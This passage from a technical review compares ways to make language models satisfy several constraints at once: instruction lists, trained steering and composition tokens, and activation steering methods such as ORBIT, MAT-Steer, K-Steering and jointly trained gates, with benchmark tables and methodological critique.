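| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
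| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |

Ten of these rules are apparently easier to follow than seven of Vasileva's constraints. Vasileva also found that constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences, lost reliability twice as fast as constraints on words.

It also matters how much of the text a constraint applies to. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents in which most constraints applied to a single section. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it falls more slowly than the share of documents that meet every constraint. In short documents, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Kimi K3 and from 0.92 to 0.81 for Claude Fable 5 between the fewest constraints per section and the most. When the constraints were far fewer but applied to the whole text, the three models scored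 only about 0.65, 0.84 and 0.65. An emotion or a language usually applies to a whole reply, so this second condition is closer to attribute control.

Most of these constraints concern form. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on both form and meaning. The models met 37.5% of the format constraints but 90.6% of the semantic requirements, such as keeping a persona. This difference may come partly from the scoring, because programs checked the format constraints and LLM judges checked most of the others. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same responses to ten instructions both ways. The share of responses scored as following all ten was 21.3% when programs checked them and 65.7% when GPT-4o did.

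In the study by Xu and colleagues, reasoning before answering raised the share of format tasks that Qwen3.5 27B passed from 22.3% to 37.6%. Vasileva found that asking models to plan first did not help, and that letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more constraints.

### Does multiplying the single success rates predict the fall?

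If failures are independent, the success rate for a whole list of instructions is the product of the rates for each instruction, just as it is for several attributes. Harada and colleagues tested this using rates measured on each instruction alone and rates measured within a list. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time, which predicts that it would follow all ten instructions in a list 54% of the time (0.94^10). In lists of ten, it followed each instruction only 85% of the time, which predicts 20% (0.85^10). It actually followed all ten in 21% of responses. Across six models, the predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points with the single-instruction rates, but by only two with the rates from the lists.

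A longer list therefore makes a model less likely to follow each instruction and gives it more chances to fail. The models in that study are old, but Eliav's results for Claude Sonnet 5 fit the same pattern. If the model followed each rule in a list of 40 as reliably as in a list of ten, it would write a perfect essay 0.938^4 = 77% of the time. It did so 23.8% of the time, even though the added rules were all of the simpler include-or-avoid kind.

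Vasileva measured how independently constraints fail by correlating failures on pairs of constraints, separately for each model and list length. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that counts them.

Multiplying averages across models doesn't work, however. With eight constraints, Vasileva's average of 41% would imply that 0.08% of responses meet them all, but 5.7% did. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never does. Their average is 40%, which would imply that 0.07% of responses meet all eight (0.4^8). But the first model meets all eight in 17% of its responses (0.8^8), so the average for the two models is 8%.

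The same problem affects the results of Xu and colleagues, who describe the decline as roughly multiplicative. Their models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Multiplying 33.4% by itself would give 11.2% for two constraints and 3.7% for three. They also kept only tasks that a strong model could solve in eight attempts, which probably removed more of the hard constraints from the longer lists.

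Some pairs of instructions do interfere with each other. When asked for both a certain number of words and a certain number of bullet points, the models in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) did 15–22% worse than on the average pair.

None of these studies measures a compositional gap, because none separates combinations that occurred in the models' training from those that didn't.

### One vector for each behavior and one for "and"

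Radevski and colleagues replace the written instructions with trained vectors, which they call *steering tokens*. Like soft prompts, these go into the model's input, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Each behavior gets a single vector, which learns to have the same effect as a written instruction:

1. The model receives a question followed by an instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish."
2. The same model receives the question followed by the behavior's vector instead.
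3. Training adjusts the vector until the model assigns similar probabilities to the words of an answer in both cases.

The loss for a question *x* and an answer *y* is

L_dist = KL( P(y | x, instruction) ‖ P(y | x, vector) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. This training is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. For each behavior, Radevski and colleagues used 50,000 examples and ten wordings of the instruction, so that the vector wouldn't depend on one phrasing. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the answers.

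They also divided the model's raw word scores by ten before turning them into probabilities. A word that scores 10 points higher than another is normally about 22,000 times as likely, but only 2.7 times as likely after the division. The vector therefore has to reproduce how the model ranks the less likely words, not just the most likely one.

The second stage also fixes the behavior vectors and trains only the *composition token*, a vector placed between two of them. The model now imitates its own response to two written instructions, such as "Answer in Spanish. Use 10 to 50 words." Because the behavior vectors can't change, the composition token has to work for many pairs.

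To keep it from turning into a copy of one of the behaviors, Radevski and colleagues add a penalty:

L_orth = Σ cos²(c, v_b)

where *c* is the composition token and the sum runs over the vectors v_b of the behaviors used in this stage. The penalty is zero if the composition token is at right angles to all of them. The total loss is L_dist + 0.5 × L_orth, so a cosine of 0.4 with one behavior and 0 with all the others adds 0.08.

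### Results for Qwen3-8B

The test uses the fifteen behaviors described earlier, and "unseen" combinations include at least one of the four held out from the pair training (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences). Programs checked the responses to 1,000 questions per combination, in every possible order, and a response counted as correct only if it showed every requested behavior. The table gives the average over all orders:

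| Method | Pairs, seen | Pairs, unseen | Triples, "seen" | Triples, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Behavior vectors in a row | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| The same with the model's vector for the word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
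| Composition token and written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

The composition token does much better than the same behavior vectors in a row, so the training on pairs was clearly useful. It matches written instructions on seen pairs and is 5.1 points ahead on unseen ones. An LLM judge rated the quality of correct answers at 4.9 out of 5 for both methods. (An activation-steering baseline scored below 2% on pairs.)

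Radevski and colleagues trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each behavior with the same distillation loss, then merged the adapters needed for a request. The merging method, DARE, randomly deletes part of each adapter's weights, scales up the rest to compensate and averages the results.

From seen to unseen pairs, the merged adapters lose 36.7 points and the vectors in a row lose 19.2. Every pair is equally new to both methods, so these drops aren't failures to generalise from seen pairs to unseen ones. A likelier explanation is that the four held-out behaviors are harder and that averaging weakens each adapter, which would matter most for hard behaviors. Scores for the single adapters would help test this, but the paper reports single-behavior results only for instructions, vectors and the two together.

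### How much of the drop is due to difficulty?

Scores with written instructions fall 18.9 points from seen to unseen pairs, although this method involves no training on either group. Radevski and colleagues attribute the drop to the unseen pairs being inherently harder. For example, German in title case conflicts with German capitalization rules. The composition token's 14.0-point drop should therefore be compared with 18.9 rather than with zero.

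The four behaviors held out of the pair training are harder even on their own, which supports this explanation. Qwen3-8B followed single instructions 94.8% of the time for the eleven behaviors used in that training and 81.6% of the time for the four held-out ones. The vectors scored 94.7% and 83.2%.

Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of how well each method should do if combining behaviors added no difficulty. If the test covers every pair from different categories, 33 of the 39 unseen pairs contain one held-out behavior and six contain two. Triples can be counted in a similar way.

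| | Instructions: expected | Instructions: actual | Composition token: expected | Composition token: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pairs | 89.9% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 90.9% |
| Unseen pairs | 75.7% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 76.9% |
| Unseen triples | 70.0% | 54.0% | 71.7% | 59.5% |

For instructions, the expected score falls by 14.2 points from seen to unseen pairs, so the difficulty of single behaviors can account for about three quarters of the 18.9-point drop. On unseen pairs, the composition token scores almost exactly as expected from its single vectors. About 1.6 points of its 5.1-point lead over instructions come from better control of single behaviors, and the other 3.5 come from combining them better.

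These estimates are rough because they assume that all behaviors within a group are equally hard. That assumption is unlikely to explain the results for unseen triples, where both methods score more than 12 points below the estimates from the single rates. Conflicts between particular behaviors could be responsible, because the drop also occurs with instructions, which were never trained on the split.

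Holding out ten of the 44 pairs used to train the composition token would show whether it works on new pairs of behaviors that both appear in other training pairs. Holding out a different set of four behaviors in each of several runs would also help, since the current four happen to be hard.

### Does the order matter?

Recent evidence is mixed on whether the order of written instructions affects how well models follow them. Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and how often models met it. Xu and colleagues found that models followed requirements from the first turn of a conversation as often as those from the last. But *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which some models favored the first items on a list and others favored the last, and another study in which models did best when the hardest constraints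 came first. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests instructions for writing code, models favored the first instruction when they received all the instructions at once and the last when they received them one at a time.

Eliav compared putting 160 rules in the system prompt, where developers usually write standing instructions, with putting them in the user's message. Claude Haiku scored 6.6 points higher with the rules in the user's message, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.7 points lower. Because the better placement can differ between models, it makes sense to test a long list of rules in both places on the model that will be used.

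Radevski and colleagues measure the effect of order as the difference between the best and worst order of a combination, averaged over combinations. For pairs on Qwen3-8B, the difference was 7.8 points with instructions, 5.3 with the composition token and 25.3 with vectors in a row, so the composition token removes most of the order effect that vectors in a row have. For triples, the differences were 18.1, 25.5 and 55.8 points, respectively. Elsewhere, the paper reports lower figures for instructions and the composition token on the same model, but their ranking is the same. Part of the increase from pairs to triples is expected, because a triple has six possible orders instead of two and the measure uses only the best and worst.

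With the best order for each unseen triple, the composition token would score 70.7% instead of 59.5%. Users can't count on this gain, because they would need to test all six orders first.

Order becomes a serious problem when four behaviors are combined. Radevski and colleagues trained another vector for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and added it to triples with Qwen3-14B. The composition token's accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions, and the best and worst orders differed by 60 points. A token trained only on pairs can therefore outperform instructions on triples but fall behind them when a fourth behavior is added.

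### What the penalty contributes

To test the penalty, Radevski and colleagues trained composition tokens for the smaller Qwen3-4B from three starting points. These are the results on unseen pairs:

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros (the default) | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| The model's vector for "and" | 55.2% | 70.8% |
| Average of the behavior vectors | 58.4% | 64.4% |

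On seen pairs, all six versions scored between 93.5% and 94.5%, so choosing between them required testing on unseen pairs. The penalty makes a large difference when training starts from the word "and", but its benefit is doubtful for the default. In a second test, Radevski and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 67.6% with a weight of 0, 65.0% with 0.25, 69.1% with 0.5 and 63.9% with 1. These scores follow no clear trend, and they span 5.2 points, more than the 2.2 points that the penalty adds in the table.

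The paper also reports conflicting results on whether the penalty reduces the difference between orders. Without the penalty, the default version has an average difference of 11.2 points in one test and 5.3 in the other. With the penalty, the average is 6.2 points, which is lower than the first figure but higher than the second. Several training runs with each setting would show how much of this is chance.

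Radevski and colleagues found that the trained composition token isn't close to any word in the model's vocabulary and lies apart from the behavior vectors in a two-dimensional plot. They see this as support for the idea that the token learned composition as a separate function. But they also say its distance from the vocabulary is expected, because it starts at zero and the penalty pushes it away from the behaviors. The accuracy on new combinations is better evidence of what the token learned.

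### Other models, and using both methods together

The advantage over instructions doesn't hold for every model. Each cell gives the accuracy on unseen pairs, then on unseen triples:

| Model | Instructions | Composition token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9% / 55.6% | 69.1% / 60.7% | 69.2% / 58.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% / 61.4% | 75.2% / 68.0% | 78.3% / 69.2% |
| Llama3-3B | 66.7% / 33.8% | 69.3% / 33.9% | 74.9% / 43.4% |
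| Llama3-8B | 67.8% / 40.2% | 67.0% / 39.5% | 76.3% / 52.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2% / 32.5% | 53.2% / 35.5% | 53.5% / 37.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8% / 30.9% | 56.9% / 28.4% | 60.9% / 37.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9% / 21.1% | 37.4% / 18.8% | 49.5% / 26.7% |

The composition token beats instructions on both tests only with the Qwen models and, barely, with Llama3-3B. It does worse than instructions on both tests with Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B. With Llama3-8B, it works well for combinations that involve letter case but badly for those that ask for 70–90 words. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the token would help much larger commercial models.

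Using written instructions and steering tokens together is the more dependable choice. The combination beats instructions alone for every model on both tests, by up to 12.7 points. It also scores higher on four behaviors with Qwen3-14B, at 67.5% compared with 64.4% for instructions alone.

But this method states each request twice, once in words and once as a vector, and repetition alone might help. Kutomanov describes a study of long conversations in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models met by 22.3 points. Those requirements were scattered over many turns, so the gain would probably be smaller for a short prompt. Radevski and colleagues didn't compare their method with writing the instructions twice, which would show how much the vectors themselves add.

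## Adding several steering vectors to a model's activations

Unlike steering tokens, which go into a model's input, steering vectors change what the model computes from that input. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's *activation*. Adding one vector to the activations can make a text more formal, and adding another can switch it to German, but adding both often fails to produce formal German.

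### How to make a steering vector

To make a vector for formality, researchers run formal and informal texts through the model and record the activations at one layer, often only those of the last token. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation with the value − mean activation without it

During generation, they replace each activation *h* with

h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α makes the value less likely. The model's weights stay as they are, and this basic method needs no training.

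The texts without the value affect what the vector represents. If researchers compared German texts only with English texts, the vector might represent "not English" as much as "German". *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 900 texts in the target language with 900 texts from the eight other languages in the study.

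The right steering strength depends on the model. A typical activation has a length of about 6 in Mistral 7B but 200 to 300 in two Gemma 2 models, so adding a vector of length 4 changes Mistral's activations a lot and Gemma's only slightly.

### Why two vectors interfere

The *projection* of an activation on a vector of length 1 measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and their sum is (1, 1). Adding this sum to an activation raises its projection on each vector by 1, the same increase as from adding that vector alone.

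Now suppose v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.6, and their sum is (1.6, 0.8). The projection on v₁ rises by 1.6, and so does the projection on v₂:

1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6

Each vector adds 0.6 in the other's direction, so the text may become too formal or too German. If their cosine were −0.6, the vectors would partly cancel, and the activations' projection onto each vector would rise by only 0.4.

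Steering vectors for different attributes can point in partly opposite or partly similar directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the "concise" and "expert" vectors in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" in the same layer.

Adjusting the strengths would be enough if overlap were the only problem. Two vectors with cosine *c* each need a strength of 1/(1 + *c*) to raise both projections by exactly 1. For *c* = 0.6, the strength is 0.625, and each projection rises by 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 1. With five vectors, there would be five equations to solve instead of two, which is still easy.

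The problem is worse when the vectors differ in length. At one layer, Ghasemi and colleagues found trait vectors whose lengths differed by a factor of 2.8. Suppose two vectors have lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45. Adding both changes the activation's projection onto the shorter one's direction by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so the activation moves away from the value that the shorter vector is meant to produce. Scaling both vectors to length 1 prevents this, but then someone must choose how strongly to apply each one.

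Later layers cause the hardest problem. Researchers measure each vector in an unsteered model. If they add a German vector at layer 6, layer 14 receives input that never occurred when they made the conciseness vector. Later layers are also nonlinear, so even orthogonal vectors can have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Plain addition with personality and language

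The most favorable results for plain addition come from personality traits. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They added them at a single layer and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies from 0 to 100:

| Strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
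|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already calm, so that vector had little to add. Feng and colleagues attribute its resistance to self-interest to safety training.

They then added and subtracted trait vectors and gave the model a personality questionnaire they had rewritten as everyday scenarios. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised the scores for both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. This worked even though some of the vectors, such as "nervous" and "careless", point in partly similar directions. However, each item in such a questionnaire measures one dimension, so the test doesn't show whether a single reply would be both outgoing and compassionate.

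On PersonalityBench, an existing benchmark, the method scored 9.60 on average, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues also let the model choose a strength from −2 to 2 for each dimension before every reply. In one scenario, an overworked food-truck owner gets an invitation to join a local association. The reply without steering politely mentions "a bit of a crunch", while the steered reply begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and sounds harassed, as the scenario requires. In such dialogues, the steered replies won up to 91% of comparisons.

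Language and conciseness were harder to combine. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each vector at a layer where it worked well alone, which was early in the model for language and near the middle for conciseness. On all four models, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding both vectors generally worked less well than writing "Answer in German" and "The answer should be brief" in the prompt.

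In one of their successful examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It replied "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen." The reply is short and in German, but it contains several grammatical errors and doesn't explain herd immunity.

The two vectors were nearly orthogonal at most depths, so orthogonality isn't enough for vectors to combine well. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may still be necessary, because the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in the late layers, and control tended to drop more for languages with a larger overlap. They call this link preliminary. They added the vectors at early and middle layers, so the late overlap can't have affected the sum directly.

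### Separating the directions

A more direct remedy is to describe each activation in terms of the vectors themselves. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, write an activation *x* as

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the steering vectors and *r* is the part of the activation at right angles to both. They change the coordinates z₁ and z₂ and then put the activation back together. Take the earlier vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (1.6, 0.8) has a projection of 1.6 on each, but its coordinates are 1 and 1. Changing one coordinate leaves the other alone.

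They tested this on warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which tend to go together. A chatbot for psychotherapy should have the first without the second. These are the percentages for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
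| Both, separated directions | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, separated and set to a position | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Separating the directions recovers some of the lost warmth, but the model steered to be warmer is still much less warm than the unsteered model.

It is also unclear why the separation helps. Adding 2 to z₁ and reconstructing the activation gives x + 2u₁, which is the same as adding the original vector with a strength of 2. The change of coordinates therefore can't by itself improve on simply adding the vector. The rise from 30.0 to 42.0 presumably comes from different strengths.

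The coordinates do matter for the method in the last row, which moves the activation to a fixed position rather than by a fixed amount. If warm texts have an average position of 5, an activation at 2 moves by 3 and one at 5 doesn't move. When vectors overlap, setting the projection onto the second would change the projection onto the first, but the coordinates can be set independently. However, this added only one point of warmth.

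#### Rotation instead of addition

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, turns the activation towards the requested values without making it longer:

1. For each value, take the mean-difference vector and a second direction that captures how individual pairs of examples vary around the mean.
2. Build one shared subspace from all these directions.
3. For each token, calculate the projection *s* on each mean-difference vector. If *s* is positive, the value gets a weight of 0. If it is negative, the weight is −s.
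4. Add up the weighted vectors to get a target direction. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to point that way, and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose two values have orthogonal vectors, and the part of an activation inside the subspace is (−3, −1). The weights are 3 and 1, so the target direction is (3, 1). The method turns this part to (3, 1), keeping its length of about 3.2. If the part is short, turning it has little effect, so the method can also add an extra push.

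Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on ToneBank, a set of questions that people could answer in several tones. GPT-4o-mini rated each requested tone from 0 to 10. For pairs of tones, Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.06 without steering, 5.72 with summed vectors and 5.94 with ORBIT. For three tones, summed vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT on two of the three models. On a second set of traits, which included empathy and humor, ORBIT had a larger lead (4.03 against 2.50 for pairs on Llama 3.2 3B).

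With three tones, ORBIT improved only 39–48% of the requested tones in the average reply. Ghasemi and colleagues also report a "geometric gain", which is positive only if the rating for every value rises. When the gain is negative, its size is misleading, because a larger improvement in one rating makes it more negative. For example, if one rating rises by 1 and another falls by 0.5, the gain is −√(1 × 0.5), or −0.71. If the first rises by 4 instead, the gain is −1.41.

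### Letting the activation determine the push

ORBIT calculates its weights from the activation with a fixed rule. In other methods, training determines how to respond to each activation.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each attribute a *gate*, which sets the strength for every token. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes an activation to

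h + Σ G_t(h) θ_t, with G_t(h) = σ(w_t · h + b_t)

where θ_t is a trained vector for attribute *t*, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate against bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones, comparing whole distributions and not just averages. Three penalties limit the changes. The first penalises open gates on good answers, which need no correction. The second keeps most gates closed even on bad answers, so that few vectors act on the same token. The third is the sum of the squared cosines between vectors, like the penalty used to train the composition token. Finally, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

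When steering for truthfulness and against bias and toxicity, MAT-Steer was about 3% more accurate on average than other methods. In longer answers, where the aims included helpfulness and coherence, it won 55.82% of comparisons with the best earlier steering method. But each test used one fixed combination of qualities that users want in every answer, so the results don't show whether the gates would work for new combinations.

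K-Steering doesn't use a fixed vector for each value. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to classify the model's activations by tone. If *L* is minus the average of the classifier's raw scores for the requested tones, they change the activation to

h − α∇L

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which those scores change fastest from the current activation, so the same request can change two activations differently. The user can also choose a tone to avoid, which adds that tone's score to *L*.

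A second classifier, trained on the activations of the final layer, measured success. In 14 of 15 comparisons, K-Steering raised that classifier's probability for the requested values more than averaged mean-difference vectors did. For three tones at once, the increase was 0.07 to 0.09, out of a possible 0.17. The classifier's probabilities for the six tones add up to 1, so three tones can average at most 1/3, and over all combinations they start at an average of 1/6.

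Oozeer and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare the methods on the combinations where the classifier measured the largest differences. Its verdict matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases, but in only two of five when the request contained three values. When the researchers steered all layers instead of one, each method won on two of six combinations and the other two were ties.

### Gates that train together

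The largest study so far appeared in October 2026. Gurgurov and colleagues kept the mean-difference vectors fixed and trained only gates, one for each value at each layer. A gate calculates the strength as

α = w · h + b

Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these strengths can exceed 1 or become negative, and a negative strength subtracts the vector. Training takes 60 examples and 32 steps. It uses the ordinary next-word loss on texts that show the value, with a penalty that keeps the strength near the model's best constant strength.

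The test covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and 126 pairs. Each pair combined one of nine output languages with one of 14 behavior values, such as humorous, serious, formal or informal. The scores are harmonic means of control and relevance, out of 100:

| | Constant vectors | Separate gates | Prompting | Joint gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 49.6 | 64.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |
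| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.7 | 50.8 | 76.6 | 82.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 60.6 | 76.7 | 81.5 |

Separate gates are each trained alone and first used together in the test. Joint gates start from the separate ones and are trained again with both vectors active, on the same pairs that the test contains. Only the separate gates' score of 64.8 is therefore a result for unseen combinations. Joint gates scored 17.7 points higher, and retraining only the second gate gave 78.3, most of that improvement.

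(The paper isn't clear about the texts for joint training. The main description has them show both values, while an appendix describes reusing the texts made for the single behavior.)

Separate gates beat prompting only on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting did unusually badly there because the model often didn't answer in English when instructed to. It scored 20.0 on that instruction even when it was the only request. On Gemma 2 9B, separate gates did worse than constant vectors.

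#### How large is the lead over prompting?

Eight of the 14 behavior values relate to safety, and models tend to refuse requests for some of them, such as toxic writing, which lowers the score for prompting. On single values, prompting averaged 94.7 for the nine languages and 82.4 for the six styles, while the gates averaged 93.1 and 71.8. The gates' overall lead on single values (84.1 against 80.3) therefore comes entirely from the safety-related values.

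Gurgurov and colleagues also tested triples of a language, a style and a safety-related value. For triples that did not involve harmful requests, joint gates averaged 82.4 on Mistral 7B and 86.2 on Aya Expanse 8B, compared with 80.2 and 84.6 for prompting. This lead of about two points is much smaller than the ten-point lead in the main results for pairs, and it required training the gates on each triple.

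#### What joint training changes

The steering vectors had low cosine similarity to each other, so their overlap can't explain why constant vectors did so badly. One measure of cancellation is the length of the combined change divided by the sum of the lengths of the two separate changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio was 0.765 with separate gates and 0.793 with joint ones. Two orthogonal changes of equal length would give 0.71, so there was little cancellation to remove.

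A more likely cause is that adding a second vector changes the activations each gate receives. A gate trained separately learned to set its vector's strength when no other vector was active, so it now has to calculate that strength from activations unlike those in its training. Joint training includes such activations. After it, both gates were more active at the same time, but they both added or both subtracted their vectors only 39% of the time, down from 71%. The gates had adapted to each other, and this may not carry over when one of them is combined with a different gate.

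Constant vectors also reduced the models' general performance. On four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average accuracy of two Llama models fell from 70.7% without steering to 41.6% with two constant vectors and 63.9% with joint gates.

Every combination needs its own joint gates, so 126 pairs require 126 training runs. Each run is short, but the number of runs grows with the number of combinations, as the need for labelled data does. To test whether jointly trained gates work in new combinations, researchers could train one German gate with several behaviors, such as humor and formality, and then use it with a behavior left out of training.

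#### The test on new languages

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested questions in seven languages that weren't part of the gates' training, including Chinese, Hindi and Greek. The model still had to answer in one of the nine languages used in training and in one of six styles. Prompting scored 0.79 out of 1, joint gates 0.68 and constant vectors 0.45. Recalculating the vectors with the new languages among the comparison texts raised the joint gates' score only to 0.69.

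So the gates keep some of their advantage over constant vectors when the questions are in an unfamiliar language. But the test includes no new output language and no new pair of values, so it doesn't measure control over unseen combinations. In the same test, prompting scored 11 points higher than the joint gates when the requests concerned only language and style.

### Why the rankings disagree

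Three of these studies tested the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, with pairs of values. They still rank the methods differently:

| Study and measure | Constant vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues, increase in classifier probability | 0.12 | 0.17 | – |
| Ghasemi and colleagues, judge's rating out of 10 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues, harmonic mean out of 100 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 41.8 |

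The first two rows both come from ToneBank, so differences in the model or questions can't explain why K-Steering is ahead in the first and behind in the second, where it falls below the unsteered model's 5.06.

One likely reason is that the two groups tuned the steering strengths differently. Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest strength that left the text coherent, typically between 0.1 and 1,024. Ghasemi and colleagues searched between 1 and 32. On Qwen 2.5 7B, their K-Steering scores for tones were almost identical to those of the unsteered model, as one would expect if the upper limit was too low. Ghasemi and colleagues also gave the classifier half as many units per layer and trained it for 5 rounds instead of 30.

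Gurgurov and colleagues changed K-Steering more fundamentally by using a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so a given request changes every activation by the same amount and in the same direction. This removes the main difference between K-Steering and adding a constant vector.

Their constant vectors may also be at a disadvantage because each strength was tuned on a single value and reused in every pair, while the other two studies tuned constant vectors for each combination. Joint gates adapt to both the pair and each activation. If constant vectors with strengths tuned for each pair came close to 82.5, adapting to the pair would explain most of the gates' success.

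Researchers outside the original study have had similar difficulties with MAT-Steer. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on pairs of traits, it scored 1.51 out of 10, compared with 1.42 without steering and 3.08 with ORBIT. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to include it but couldn't tune it well, and the second value often had little visible effect. They stress that this doesn't prove the method is ineffective.

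The ranking also depends on the task. Averaged over the nine models, ORBIT scored 77.9 when the answer had to be in English, ahead of constant vectors at 70.6. When the answer had to be in Japanese, ORBIT scored 32.6, behind constant vectors at 42.3. ORBIT could have ranked first in a study with fewer distant languages.

The scorers also measure different things. A classifier of final-layer activations can detect a change that readers would hardly notice in the text. GPT-4o-mini rated the tone of the text itself, but it already gave unsteered replies about 5 out of 10 for pairs of tones, which leaves less room for improvement. Gurgurov and colleagues used a language identifier and judges from the Qwen family. They checked the main judge against two larger Qwen models, which agreed with it on about 92% of the items, but judges from one family may make the same mistakes.
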